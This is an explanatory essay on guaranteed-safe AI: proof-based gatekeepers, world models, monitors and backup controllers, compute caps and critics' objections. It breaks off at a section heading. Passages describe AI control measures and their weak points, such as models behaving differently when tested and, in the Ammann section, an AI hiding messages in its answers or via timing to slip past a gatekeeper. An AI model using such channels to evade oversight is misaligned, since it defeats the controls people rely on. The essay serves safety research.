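# What advocates of guaranteed-safe AI propose if AI development does not slow down

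## What guaranteed-safe AI promises and why it needs time

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach that aims to give an AI system a quantitative, checkable guarantee that it will stay within a stated safety limit. The limit can be absolute, meaning the system never does a certain thing, or probabilistic, such as a less than one in ten thousand chance that the system injures someone. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already have to meet roughly this strict a certification standard. Developers release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, with weaker assurance, after testing them and fixing the problems they find.

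*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined and named the approach. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The first author, David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, was by then directing Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's public page, *Safeguarded AI*, sets nuclear power and passenger aviation as the standard to match. Advocates expected the work to take years, and many hoped that AI development would slow down in the meantime or that governments would agree on how companies may deploy powerful AI.

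### Tests and proofs

A safety test takes a sample. An evaluator writes a finite list of prompts, collects the model's answers and counts the unsafe ones. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of the British programme, set this practice beside the standard he wanted. The usual rule is to ship the model if the rate of unsafe answers on the list is at most p per cent. His rule is:

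for every starting condition C in I, the probability of an unsafe outcome, given C, is at most p per cent

Here I is an infinite family of conditions that the system might plausibly meet in use. The difference lies in the words "for every".

Testing can show that a model has a problem, but good results give little confidence about prompts that nobody tried. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. Testing a sample of prompts is least reliable when an adversary is better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, or when a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

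Testing can still produce numerical estimates of risk. If a driverless car covers a million miles without its safety driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That estimate holds only for similar roads and similar drivers, and people may drive more aggressively around such cars as they get used to them. Any safety claim rests on assumptions like these, and Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to write them down so that a regulator can challenge them.

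Formal verification is the main technique for doing better than sampling. It means proving by machine-checked mathematics that a system meets a specification for every input the proof covers. A finite proof can cover infinitely many cases. For example, school algebra is enough to prove that the sum of any two odd numbers is even, without checking every pair.

### World model, specification, verifier

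The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues has three parts. The *specification* states precisely what the system must or must not do. Dalrymple's thesis gives an example for an AI controller: there must be less than a one in ten thousand chance that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of the environment in which the system acts. Without one, a proof can only relate the system's inputs to its outputs, whereas harm usually comes from what the outputs cause. The model can leave out most of the world, but it has to cover every effect that is relevant to the specification. Where its makers are unsure, it should allow for too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

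The *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification, given the world model. The strongest kind produces a proof. The paper also allows weaker results, such as a reliable upper bound on the probability of failure, and grades the world model, specification and verifier by strength. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. Advocates' hopes for the programme rest largely on this difference, because it lets an untrusted AI do the searching.

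A guarantee of this kind is only as reliable as the world model. If a proof covers n steps and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the real system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 100,000 steps and an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is about 90 per cent.

### A pump that stays below its limit

Take a controller that switches a pump on and off to keep fluid in a vessel under pressure. The specification is that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar. The world model is a short list:

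- While the pump runs, the pressure rises by at most 0.2 bar per second. While it is off, the pressure does not rise.
- The gauge is never wrong by more than 0.2 bar.
- The controller reads the gauge once a second, and the pump stops within half a second of an order to stop.
- At the start the pump is off and the pressure is at most 10 bar.

The controller follows one rule: run the pump for the next second only if the gauge shows 9.5 bar or less.

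The proof shows that one condition holds at every reading: the pressure is at most 9.9 bar if the pump is running and at most 10 bar if it is off. The condition holds at the start. Suppose it holds at a given reading. If the gauge shows 9.5 or less, the true pressure is at most 9.7, and a second of pumping raises it to at most 9.9. If the gauge shows more than 9.5, the controller signals the pump to stop. A running pump may continue for half a second, raising the pressure by 0.1 bar from at most 9.9 to at most 10, while a pump that is already off adds nothing. In both cases the condition holds at the next reading, so it holds at every reading, and the pressure never exceeds 10 bar between readings.

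The same argument works for other numbers. Let T be the switching point, e the gauge error, r the fastest rise in pressure, Δ the time between readings, d the stopping delay and L the limit. The controller is safe if T + e + r(Δ + d) ≤ L. In this example, the left side is 9.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 10. A test bench might run for a year without the gauge under-reading by its full error at the same moment that the pump takes its longest to stop.

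The proof covers only the rule and the list. It no longer applies to the real vessel if the gauge reads half a bar low, a replacement pump is stronger, or a fire heats the fluid while the pump is off. The specification is also incomplete, because a pump that never starts satisfies it.

Engineers have done this with real equipment. Cassez, Jessen and colleagues, in *Automatic Synthesis of Robust and Optimal Controllers*, studied an oil pump made by Hydac Electronics, where the oil level in a tank determines the pressure and has to stay between 4.9 and 25.1 litres. Hydac's engineers had written a controller that showed no unsafe behaviour in simulation. The full 400-line program was too complex for the researchers' proof tool, but in a simplified version they found that small fluctuations in demand could push the level out of bounds after four cycles. They then used software to generate a new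 controller and proved it safe against stated errors in demand, level readings and timing. The new controller also performed better in simulation, keeping about a third less oil in the tank than Hydac's own.

The assumption about the gauge can fail badly. In September 2018, a crew in Massachusetts disconnected an old gas main that still held the regulators' pressure-sensing lines, according to the NTSB, the US board that investigates transport and pipeline accidents. As pressure in the disconnected pipe fell, the system compensated by sending out gas above the maximum permitted pressure, Claims Journal (2018) reported. Fires and explosions followed, and the utility cut off gas to 10,894 customers. The NTSB blamed weak engineering management. A safety proof that assumed the sensing lines gave the right pressure would not have prevented the accident.

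Attackers can deliberately break assumptions. Castellanos, Maghenem and colleagues, in *Provable Adversarial Safety in Cyber-Physical Systems*, proved that a water-treatment test plant was safe if nobody attacked it, then showed that an attacker who controlled a single valve or pump could make it unsafe. They changed the control logic and proved the plant safe against that attack, but no control logic was enough against an attacker who controlled two such devices.

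Writing the proof at least exposes assumptions. While verifying a heating controller in *Safe Temperature Regulation*, Isasa, Abou El Wafa and colleagues found that it was safe only if the heater had enough power to start raising the temperature as soon as it came on. They added that condition, finished the proof and ran the controller successfully on a physical device.

A proof's *trusted base* is everything it assumes, which for software includes the machine it runs on. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with a famous correctness proof. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, its trusted base consists of about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as the formal model predicts. The seL4 team considers such assumptions much more likely to cause trouble than the program that checks the proof, but that program is also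 part of the trusted base. In July 2026 the developers of Lean (2026), a widely used proof checker, fixed a flaw that let a malicious program get any statement accepted as a theorem. By then, Openwall (2026) reported, someone had published a false disproof of a well-known conjecture that passed both Lean and an independent checker.

### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple's programme aimed to require proof before deployment. A *gatekeeper* is a component that lets an AI's output take effect only if the output meets the specification with the required guarantee. The AI itself can remain a black box. Frontier models help experts write the world model and the specification, which people then audit, and they also search for the proof. A small, verified checker then checks the proof. Once the system is in service, monitors look for signs that the world model no longer fits, and a simpler backup controller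 takes over if so.

### Why the full programme takes years

For a pump, all of this fits on a page. For an AI system that advises patients or runs a power grid, somebody first has to build the world model. Engineers can write one by hand for an aircraft controller, but for most other settings, models good enough to support a proof "remain challenging to construct", in the words of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). People are the hardest to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and readable, and suggest proving safety for a whole range of things a person might do. This approach is sound, but if the range is wide, few useful actions may be provably safe.

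Then somebody has to specify harm. A pressure limit of ten bar is easy to write down, but whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable proxy for harm tends to stop matching actual harm once a capable system optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues also want acceptable levels of risk to be set through collective deliberation, which is rarely quick.

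Proofs also have to scale to larger systems. Nora Ammann wrote the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026 as the programme's new director. She observes that the effort needed for proofs has historically scaled poorly with system size. She writes that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, though AI tools could change this considerably. As they do, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind the proofs, which people still have to audit.

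The last obstacle is adoption. A developer who works only through gatekeepers gives up speed and revenue, and a rival who does not may pull ahead. Dalrymple's thesis models this as a game between two players who each choose mainstream AI or AI with guarantees. It assumes a 50 per cent chance of an accident with mainstream AI and 0.6 per cent with guarantees. The restrictions last ten years, during which guaranteed AI earns about 17 per cent of what unrestricted AI would. On a scale where 0 is an accident and 1 is winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out well, a player can expect:

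| | Rival chooses guarantees | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses guarantees** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Player chooses mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by matching the other. The exact payoffs deserve little weight, because the inputs are rough and the 50 per cent reflects ignorance more than an estimate. The structure matters more, because it shows that restraint benefits a player only if that player can count on the rival to show restraint too, for about a decade. Dalrymple hoped that a scientific consensus would make such a commitment possible if the work took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's value along the way.

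### If the time does not come

A *slowdown* is any pause, cap or binding agreement that delays more capable AI long enough for safety work to catch up. An agreement to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers would have had much the same effect. But in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and by May 2026 Ammann thought a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely.

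Without a slowdown, companies deploy the most capable models years before anyone can prove much about them. Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI have responded to this prospect in four ways. Some would use verified software to defend power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure against attacks that AI makes easier. Others would seek partial guarantees for systems built on unverified models, for instance by adding a component that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. A third response is to accept alignment that developers judge by observation and testing, without proof. The fourth is to keep pressing for a slowdown.

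## 2023 to mid-2024: what the first plans offered if no slowdown came

The first plans for guaranteed-safe AI appeared between August 2023 and May 2024 and differed on the role of a slowdown. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro doubted that governments would stop companies from building very powerful AI, and wanted computer chips that would not run unproved software. Dalrymple's 2023 plan needed a worldwide limit on computing power. By early 2024 he hoped successful demonstrations would lead rivals to an agreement. Nobody wrote a separate plan for a world without a slowdown, but every plan named smaller uses of proof that would be worth having anyway.

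### Chips that refuse unproved code

In *Provably safe systems*, a manifesto dated 6 September, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed a plan that did not assume a slowdown. They saw "little indication" that the regulations then in draft would withstand competitive pressure and prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI in 2027 or 2032, depending on the definition.

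Tegmark and Omohundro proposed combining *proof-carrying code* with *provably compliant hardware*. Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. The hardware checks the proof and runs only software that has one. AI may write the program and the proof, but people keep control of the specification and the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that the deployed programs would mostly not be neural networks, which seemed too messy to verify. A neural network would discover how to do a task, and other AI tools would then rewrite its method as ordinary code.

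The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI". The argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A powerful AGI may find that way and will use it if the AGI is malicious.

The reasoning holds for a finite system that the axioms describe completely, since one could in principle check every state. But a developer usually knows only that nobody has *found* a proof, and a safe system may have no proof short enough to find. The argument therefore shows that people cannot be certain of safety without a proof, not that every unproved system will fail. Tegmark and Omohundro partly grant this when they write that infrastructure might be safe without any explicit proof, but that people would have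 to make decisions without knowing that it was safe. They write in the abstract that proof is the only path that guarantees safe AGI, and in a later section that it is probably the only way to avoid existential risk. Only the later claim would rule out a fallback, and the argument does not support it.

They offered no second-best method for controlling AGI itself. They considered training on human feedback valuable but inadequate, and asked supporters of other approaches to explain how they would guarantee success. Their fallback was to protect everything around the AI, because its computations harm people only when they lead to actions. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. A synthesis machine that requires a proof of safety would stop the attack even if nobody controlled the AI that designed the virus.

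They listed four uses that did not have to wait for a definition of harm to humanity:

- **Cybersecurity:** nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.
- **Blockchains:** an AI cannot steal cryptocurrency by exploiting flaws in the software.
- **Privacy:** encrypted messages stay secret, including when a user resets a password or changes phones.
- **Critical infrastructure:** individual systems are secure, and so are the connections between them.

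Their example of poor infrastructure security also shows the limits of such proofs. They write that for 15 years the code guarding against unauthorised launches of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros. A proof that the missiles would launch only with the correct code would have been valid that whole time, even though the code was easy to guess.

Other uses would restrict AI directly. Software could have an expiry date, or a chip could work only in permitted places. A chip could also need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, an idea Tegmark and Omohundro credit to Anthony Aguirre. A regulator would issue the tokens to approved projects and, if the tokens expired quickly, could shut a project down by withholding new ones. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to secure nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then AI chips, chip factories and their suppliers. They noted that control over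 chips could also limit how fast frontier AI advances.

The plan is weakest here because it requires every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to block unproved code, under a global standard with the force of law. Governments that could not resist competitive pressure enough to regulate AGI would hardly find it easier to impose this standard. In 2023, the rule would also have kept frontier models off such chips, since nobody could prove much about them, and so would itself have drastically slowed AI development. Tegmark later explicitly asked for a slowdown.

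The authors were hopeful that automated proving would improve quickly. Automated provers had gone from proving 56.5 per cent of the theorems in one large library in 2020 to 82.6 per cent in 2022. The authors also expected AI to shorten searches by splitting long proofs into parts. If the number of candidate proofs doubles with each added symbol, searching for one 40-symbol proof covers about a trillion candidates, while searching for two 20-symbol proofs covers about two million. They conceded that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into verifiable code might already have to be AGI, which could be too late, so they also wanted separate AI tools to study the network from outside.

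### A worldwide limit on computing power

Dalrymple had published his own plan, *A list of core AI safety problems*, two weeks earlier, in August 2023. It lists thirteen problems and gives mostly technical answers. A powerful AI would work inside a sealed computing environment, and only plans that provably met the specification would leave it. If the software could not prove a tight enough limit on the risk, the plan would stay inside. Dalrymple called this "a flop rather than a foom", foom being slang for a runaway increase in AI capability.

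A flop is harmless only as long as nobody else releases something unsafe. Problem 11 on the list is that somebody does, possibly after stealing the system. Dalrymple's solution was "effectively-global Compute Thresholds" (limits on computing power that apply nearly everywhere) and the monitoring to enforce them. He had no technical answer to this problem. In the discussion below the list, he put deliberate misuse of superintelligence under the same item.

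The plan therefore assumed a cap. Dalrymple thought a cap was achievable because dangerous capabilities seemed, "for now", to need large amounts of hardware, which governments could control as they control dangerous substances. The plan was also meant to give people more time to work out what values more powerful AI should have, by using systems limited to preventing catastrophes and to a few bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water.

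Dalrymple also made the political case in person at the international AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In a dialogue with tutor vals, published on the web forum LessWrong in 2026, he recalled that he had been "heavily in favour of international governance in 2023" and had made "some strong speeches" at the summit. He also said that the world would have been better off pausing in 2023. The list of August 2023 supports these recollections. At the summit, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple discovered how similar their research plans were, and they credit it as a key cause of their joint paper of May 2024.

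### From a demonstration to an agreement

An early draft of Dalrymple's approach dates from December 2022. davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, later added a note that his thesis for the British programme had largely replaced it. In the thesis, first published in February 2024, the order of events changed: the agreement would come after the technology had proved its worth. Dalrymple called this his "most aspirational theory of change":

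1. Researchers show that AI behind a gatekeeper outperforms current practice in at least one narrow field, such as balancing a power grid or running clinical trials, where full use would be worth billions of pounds.
2. The result convinces scientists that AI with guarantees is a workable route to superhuman abilities.
3. This consensus leads rival developers and states to agree to use frontier AI only in that form.
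4. While the restrictions last, guaranteed systems strengthen society's defences until the risk from rogue AI is acceptable.
5. The restrictions end, and people can use superhuman AI freely.

A temporary slowdown in deployment was now an intended result. Everything after step 2 depends on the game described earlier, in which each player does best by matching the other. Matching is best if the chance of an accident with mainstream AI is 50 per cent, as the thesis assumes, but not at every probability.

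Let p be that chance. If the rival chooses guarantees, a player who also chooses them has an expected value of about 0.66. A player who chooses mainstream AI instead wins the race 95 per cent of the time and has an expected value of about 0.95(1 − p) + 0.03, where 0.03 is the value of the cases in which the safe rival wins. Mainstream AI has the higher expected value if p is below about a third. An agreement to choose guarantees then fails even between players who trust each other, because each gains by breaking it. If p is above about 93 per cent, guarantees are the better choice whatever the rival does.

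These figures assume that the players discount future benefits by 5.33 per cent a year. If they are more patient and discount by 1 per cent, another rate in the thesis, the lower threshold falls from a third to about 9 per cent. Showing that guarantees work would not have been enough to bring about an agreement. The players would also have had to believe that ordinary AI was quite dangerous, and care about the long term.

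The plan also rested on "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available", which ARIA stated plainly only when it abandoned the plan. Dual-use AI is AI that people can use for both good and harm. The programme aimed to demonstrate a way of offering powerful AI that was much less risky than a general chat service. This approach protects the public only if attackers cannot get an equally capable model elsewhere and use it without a gatekeeper.

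Dalrymple took leaks from his own programme seriously, because a method for making AI meet any specification would also work for someone with a harmful one. He wanted the machine-learning research done at a secure institution, under non-disclosure agreements and with trade secrets preferred to patents, so that its results would not "proliferate irreversibly". He relied on the agreement for everyone else's models. Tegmark and Omohundro had been more pessimistic. They noted that a Meta model's weights had leaked within a week of its release to academics, and concluded that safety had to be built into the hardware.

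Dalrymple expected success in any one of the programme's three parts to be valuable, even if no agreement came. Each part was meant to answer a different doubt: that nobody can specify safety in the real world, that AI trained to meet a specification cannot compete, and that nobody would adopt it. But a better controller for the power grid does not protect against an unrestricted model elsewhere unless it also makes the grid harder to attack. ARIA later revised the thesis to add ideas for international cooperation, including joint workshops, coordinated funding and information-sharing. These would have helped research, but they fall well short of an agreement on how to deploy AI.

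### Grading a guarantee

The joint paper of May 2024 made partial success easier to describe. In it, Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts of a guarantee by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
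| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests randomly generated from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logic in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
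| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
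| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

ChatGPT at its release would score near the bottom. It had no explicit world model (level 0), people judged whether its answers were acceptable (level 1), and its developer relied on tests, with some automated searching at best (level 1 or 2). Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is a level 2 specification because it is in natural language and an AI interprets it.

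The Hydac oil pump scores much higher. Its specification, that the oil level stays between two limits, is at level 3, and the proof is at level 9. Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-built world models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. Level 3 seems a better fit for the pump's model, because it rests on engineers' knowledge of the machine and was not derived from physics.

The paper allows different parts of one system to be modelled at different levels, which a self-driving car needs. Its makers might model the sensors at level 5 and other road users much more loosely. The specification can also apply to the whole car. Engineers can specify that the car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can define exactly what it means to recognise one correctly.

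This allowed partial guarantees. A team could pair a narrow specification with a strong verifier to build, for example, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof needs little knowledge of biology, but it does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. To cover new pathogens, the team would need a world model that links molecular structure to disease. A team could also use a weaker verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees, but their definition of guaranteed-safe AI also allows risk estimates that become reliable only as the computation continues.

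### If AI arrives before the proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues described AI progress using Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, a scale of dangerous capabilities on which many models of the time were at level 2 and human-level abilities begin around level 4. Because nobody knew when models would reach each level, the researchers recommended an "anytime" portfolio. Developers would use tests and other easy methods straight away while research continued on stronger guarantees, so that the best available protection would be ready whenever it was needed.

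They expected "quick partial successes" even if the most ambitious plans failed. Their examples included provably secure software, verified sensors, remote off-switches and chips that work only in certain places. They thought it especially important to protect water supplies, power grids, nuclear plants and communications. AI could translate old programs into safer languages with a proof that the new version behaves the same, or rebuild vulnerable software and hardware without the flaws.

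They also wanted to use AI to speed up the proofs. Language models would turn mathematical and computer-science literature into formal statements, and a second system would try to prove them. Each success would supply training data for both. They considered this fairly safe because a system that deals only with mathematics and a proof checker would learn little about the outside world. But the isolation is incomplete, because their design starts with general language models, which already contain a good deal of information about the world.

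The paper does not make any of this conditional on a slowdown, but it suggests how proofs could support one. Proofs could show that a data centre was respecting a legal cap on computing power, and states that distrust each other could check them, much as inspections have supported nuclear treaties.

The proposed early uses differ in how much international cooperation they need. A water company can replace a vulnerable program with a verified one without other countries' cooperation. An off-switch restrains only AI running on chips fitted with it, so developers can avoid it by buying other chips unless governments agree to ban them.

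## August 2024 to early 2025: critics, and a narrower claim in reply

From August 2024, critics published detailed objections to the first plans. The boldest claim they faced came from Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023), which called for making harm impossible "according to the laws of physics", even for a superintelligent adversary. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* replied that nobody can model the world well enough to prove such things. In early 2025 Nora Ammann, a co-author of the joint paper, defended a narrower claim. Her *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) argued that proofs could cover software and well-understood engineered systems such as power grids, but probably not chatbots.

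### Fourteen projects for a world without a pause

Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro, also co-authors of the joint paper, wrote *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024) on the assumption that no pause would last. If the United States stopped, China or another country could gain by speeding up, and anyone could put a powerful model's weights online. They expected governments to act only after AI had caused a disaster, such as an attack that shut down a power grid, and wanted plans ready for the demand for secure infrastructure that would follow. They listed fourteen projects:

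| Aim | Projects |
|---|---|
| Better specifications | Tools for writing them; a library of reusable ones |
| Software and mathematics | Translation between proof languages; provable bounds for machine-learning methods; formal models of security and cryptography |
| Models of physical systems | Formal rules for each branch of engineering; a model of mechanical engineering in particular; digital twins, which are simulations of specific real systems |
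| Demonstrations | A system that a stated adversary provably cannot push into an unsafe state; an unpickable mechanical lock; tamper-evident sensors and other secure hardware; small networks with proofs from hardware to software |
| Wider use | A standard development process; industry standards and treaty verification |

Most of this was preparation for later AI tools. A team might spend a year building a verified controller by hand, but Goldhaber and Omohundro thought an AI tool might produce one in an afternoon two years later if somebody had written down the requirements. They imagined groups adapting Meta's Llama 4 in 2025 to replace the world's flawed software with verified versions, which proved far too optimistic.

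Wei Dai, a cryptography expert, asked in the discussion how such modest projects could be an alternative to pausing AI. Omohundro answered that they were a first stage, needed before anyone could build anything more ambitious. He had signed an open letter calling for a pause and thought one "would be great if it were possible", but he expected it to gain only a little time, which people would still have to use to work out provable safety.

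### Proofs cover a model

Dickson's first objection was that mathematical proofs are about symbols, not physical machines. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure, but they proved nothing about the descent itself or the effects of a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50 to about 40 per cent.

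Similarly, makers of self-driving cars have a strong financial reason to prove that their cars will not crash, and they use formal methods, but no car comes with such a proof. Dickson concluded that people would at best get guarantees about rough approximations of an AI's behaviour, over short periods.

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing Python programs, and had declined an offer to co-author the joint paper. He made much the same objection to its three-part framework, arguing that a developer who proves a system is safe in a world model still has to convince everyone that the model matches the world. The framework, he said, took the problem and "just moved it around a bit". He would rather researchers worked directly on what could go wrong.

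Ammann agreed that every guarantee is about a model, but replied that the model can be vague as long as it is not wrong, a property called *sound over-approximation*. A model is sound if the outcomes it allows after an action include everything that can really happen. A proof that none of the allowed outcomes is harmful then covers the real ones too. The pump model was an over-approximation because it gave only an upper limit on how fast the pressure would rise.

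If M is vague, it may include harmful outcomes that cannot really happen, and the gatekeeper will then block a safe action. Omohundro gave the example of a program that has to find limits for x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The simplest method treats the two x's as unrelated and concludes that the answer lies between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. More careful methods track the connection, but this takes a lot of computation when the calculation is long. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's reply, called it "risible" to claim that sound models could be tight enough to be useful.

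That is too sweeping, since the Hydac oil pump had just such a model, and its new controller outperformed the old one. But neither Ammann nor anyone else in the debate produced such a model for a system as large as a power grid. Soundness is also an assumption about the world that no proof can establish, and it can fail as badly as the assumption about the sensing lines in Massachusetts.

Ammann also relied on the monitors and backup controller in Dalrymple's plan. Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. However, the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, so it makes sense to monitor whether it is. A backup controller can switch off a pump, but it may act too late to contain other harms, such as a virus that somebody has already released.

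### People, viruses and missing measurements

Dickson's second objection was that the most worrying threats involve people and living cells, which are too complicated to model. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of an artificially simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and Dickson argued that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would mean simulating a whole body for years. A model of misinformation would have to include the minds of the people who might read a chatbot's answer, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

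His third objection was that a precise simulation also needs precise starting data. Google researchers had spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain. Their map took up 1.4 petabytes and still needed correction by hand. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes of data.

Ammann's reply to the third objection is convincing when applied to many machines. An exact prediction needs exact starting data, but a safety proof may need only a limit on them. The pump proof, for example, required only that the starting pressure be at most 10 bar. She mostly conceded the objection for systems that involve people. She thought guaranteed-safe AI poorly suited to problems that depend on what individuals do, unless their behaviour averages out over large numbers. She thought it also poorly suited to natural language, where formally specifying safety "seems intractable".

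DNA synthesis was the hardest case to settle, because the two sides had different specifications in mind. Hatfield-Dodds thought Tegmark and Omohundro wanted a proof that a sequence is safe for humans, and said that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro said they had never proposed such a proof. Their proposal was that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the synthesis machine would make only those. Unlike a list of forbidden sequences, this also stops unknown pathogens, but it relies on the board's judgement and blocks every new sequence until the board approves it, and much biological research consists of making new sequences. In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's projects, Hatfield-Dodds had already asked for a specification of safety for a biology laboratory that would not also block the legitimate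 research of the biologist Kevin Esvelt.

Ammann suggested a specification between these two. She would show that a virus cannot infect people by comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling whether any pair would let the virus in. This requires modelling only a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres, rather than a whole body. The test would also rule out some useful gene therapies, so she proposed preparing antibodies against each risky protein and refusing to make only the proteins that no antibody works against. She admitted that this is too hard at present. It also misses a route Dickson had mentioned, in which somebody uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert harmful DNA directly into a cell.

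### Whether AI would help in time

Dickson's fourth objection was to the hope that AI would do the difficult work. He accepted that AI would get better at finding proofs, but modelling and specification come first, and he saw little sign of progress there. He argued that AGI would only match human experts, who had already put millions of hours into these problems. Superintelligence might solve them, but he wrote that it would be too late by then.

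Ammann expected AI to help much sooner, by assisting the people who write the models. It would suggest missing parts and look for surprising consequences of a draft, and experts would check the result. She pointed to WorldCoder, an early system of this kind, and to miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems on which automated provers' scores had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. AI has since become much better at proofs, but Dickson had never disputed the part about proofs.

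His argument about AGI is weaker than it looks. Thousands of expert-level systems working day and night could write specifications that no human team has time for, even if no single system is more capable than a good engineer. They would speed up brain scans and virus experiments much less, because those depend on laboratory equipment and on how fast cells grow, so here too engineered systems have better prospects than biology.

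### The narrower claim

Hatfield-Dodds had also argued that nobody can verify the weights of a large model, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Formal tools cannot handle that many numbers, and a proof that treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact would describe a different system. Ammann largely agreed but replied that a gatekeeper does not need to verify the weights.

She also rejected Dickson's description of the goal as a failure rate of zero. The joint paper by Dalrymple and colleagues had already allowed weaker guarantees. A commenter on Dickson's post complained that he had attacked the boldest version and ignored the rest. The complaint has some merit, but Tegmark and Omohundro themselves had put that version in their subtitle.

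In early 2025, Ammann stated the approach's limits more plainly than advocates had before. Ammann wrote that it was a way to contain systems that are too dangerous to use directly but cannot yet discover and exploit new physics by calculation alone, and that it would not make an AI's goals good. Within that range, Ammann thought the best uses were power grids, supply chains, research processes, and verified software and hardware. Each application would be narrow, but a good method could produce many of them. Omohundro, however, still maintained in his comment that any approach effective against powerful AI must use formal methods.

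Ammann described two techniques that make bounded systems easier to verify. One addresses the criticism that proofs will hold only over short periods. An advanced controller runs the system, and a simple backup can return it to safety from certain states, called recoverable states. Before each step, the verifier checks only that the system will remain recoverable for the next two steps or so. If it won't, the backup takes over immediately, while it can still return the system to safety. This technique doesn't require long-term proofs, but it works only where a safe state exists and the backup can reach it in time.

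Her second technique limits hidden messages. A clever AI might offer a plan that meets the specification but also carries a signal to another AI or manipulates the person who reads it. If the AI has to prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only choose whether to give the answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, the choice among them could carry ten bits. A commenter on her post noted that the AI could still send information through how long it took or how much energy it used.

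Hatfield-Dodds objected, in reply to Ammann, that advocates talk about closed, well-understood settings when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but about powerful general AI when arguing that they are necessary. Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work the approach could cover. Nobody gave a figure, although the answer largely determines whether companies would accept the restriction. Hatfield-Dodds expected ordinary machine learning to outperform explicit software at many tasks. He also thought that restricting AI to the role of a tool would not last, because a user can repeatedly ask the tool what to do next and carry out its answer.

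### An $11,000 bet on a lock

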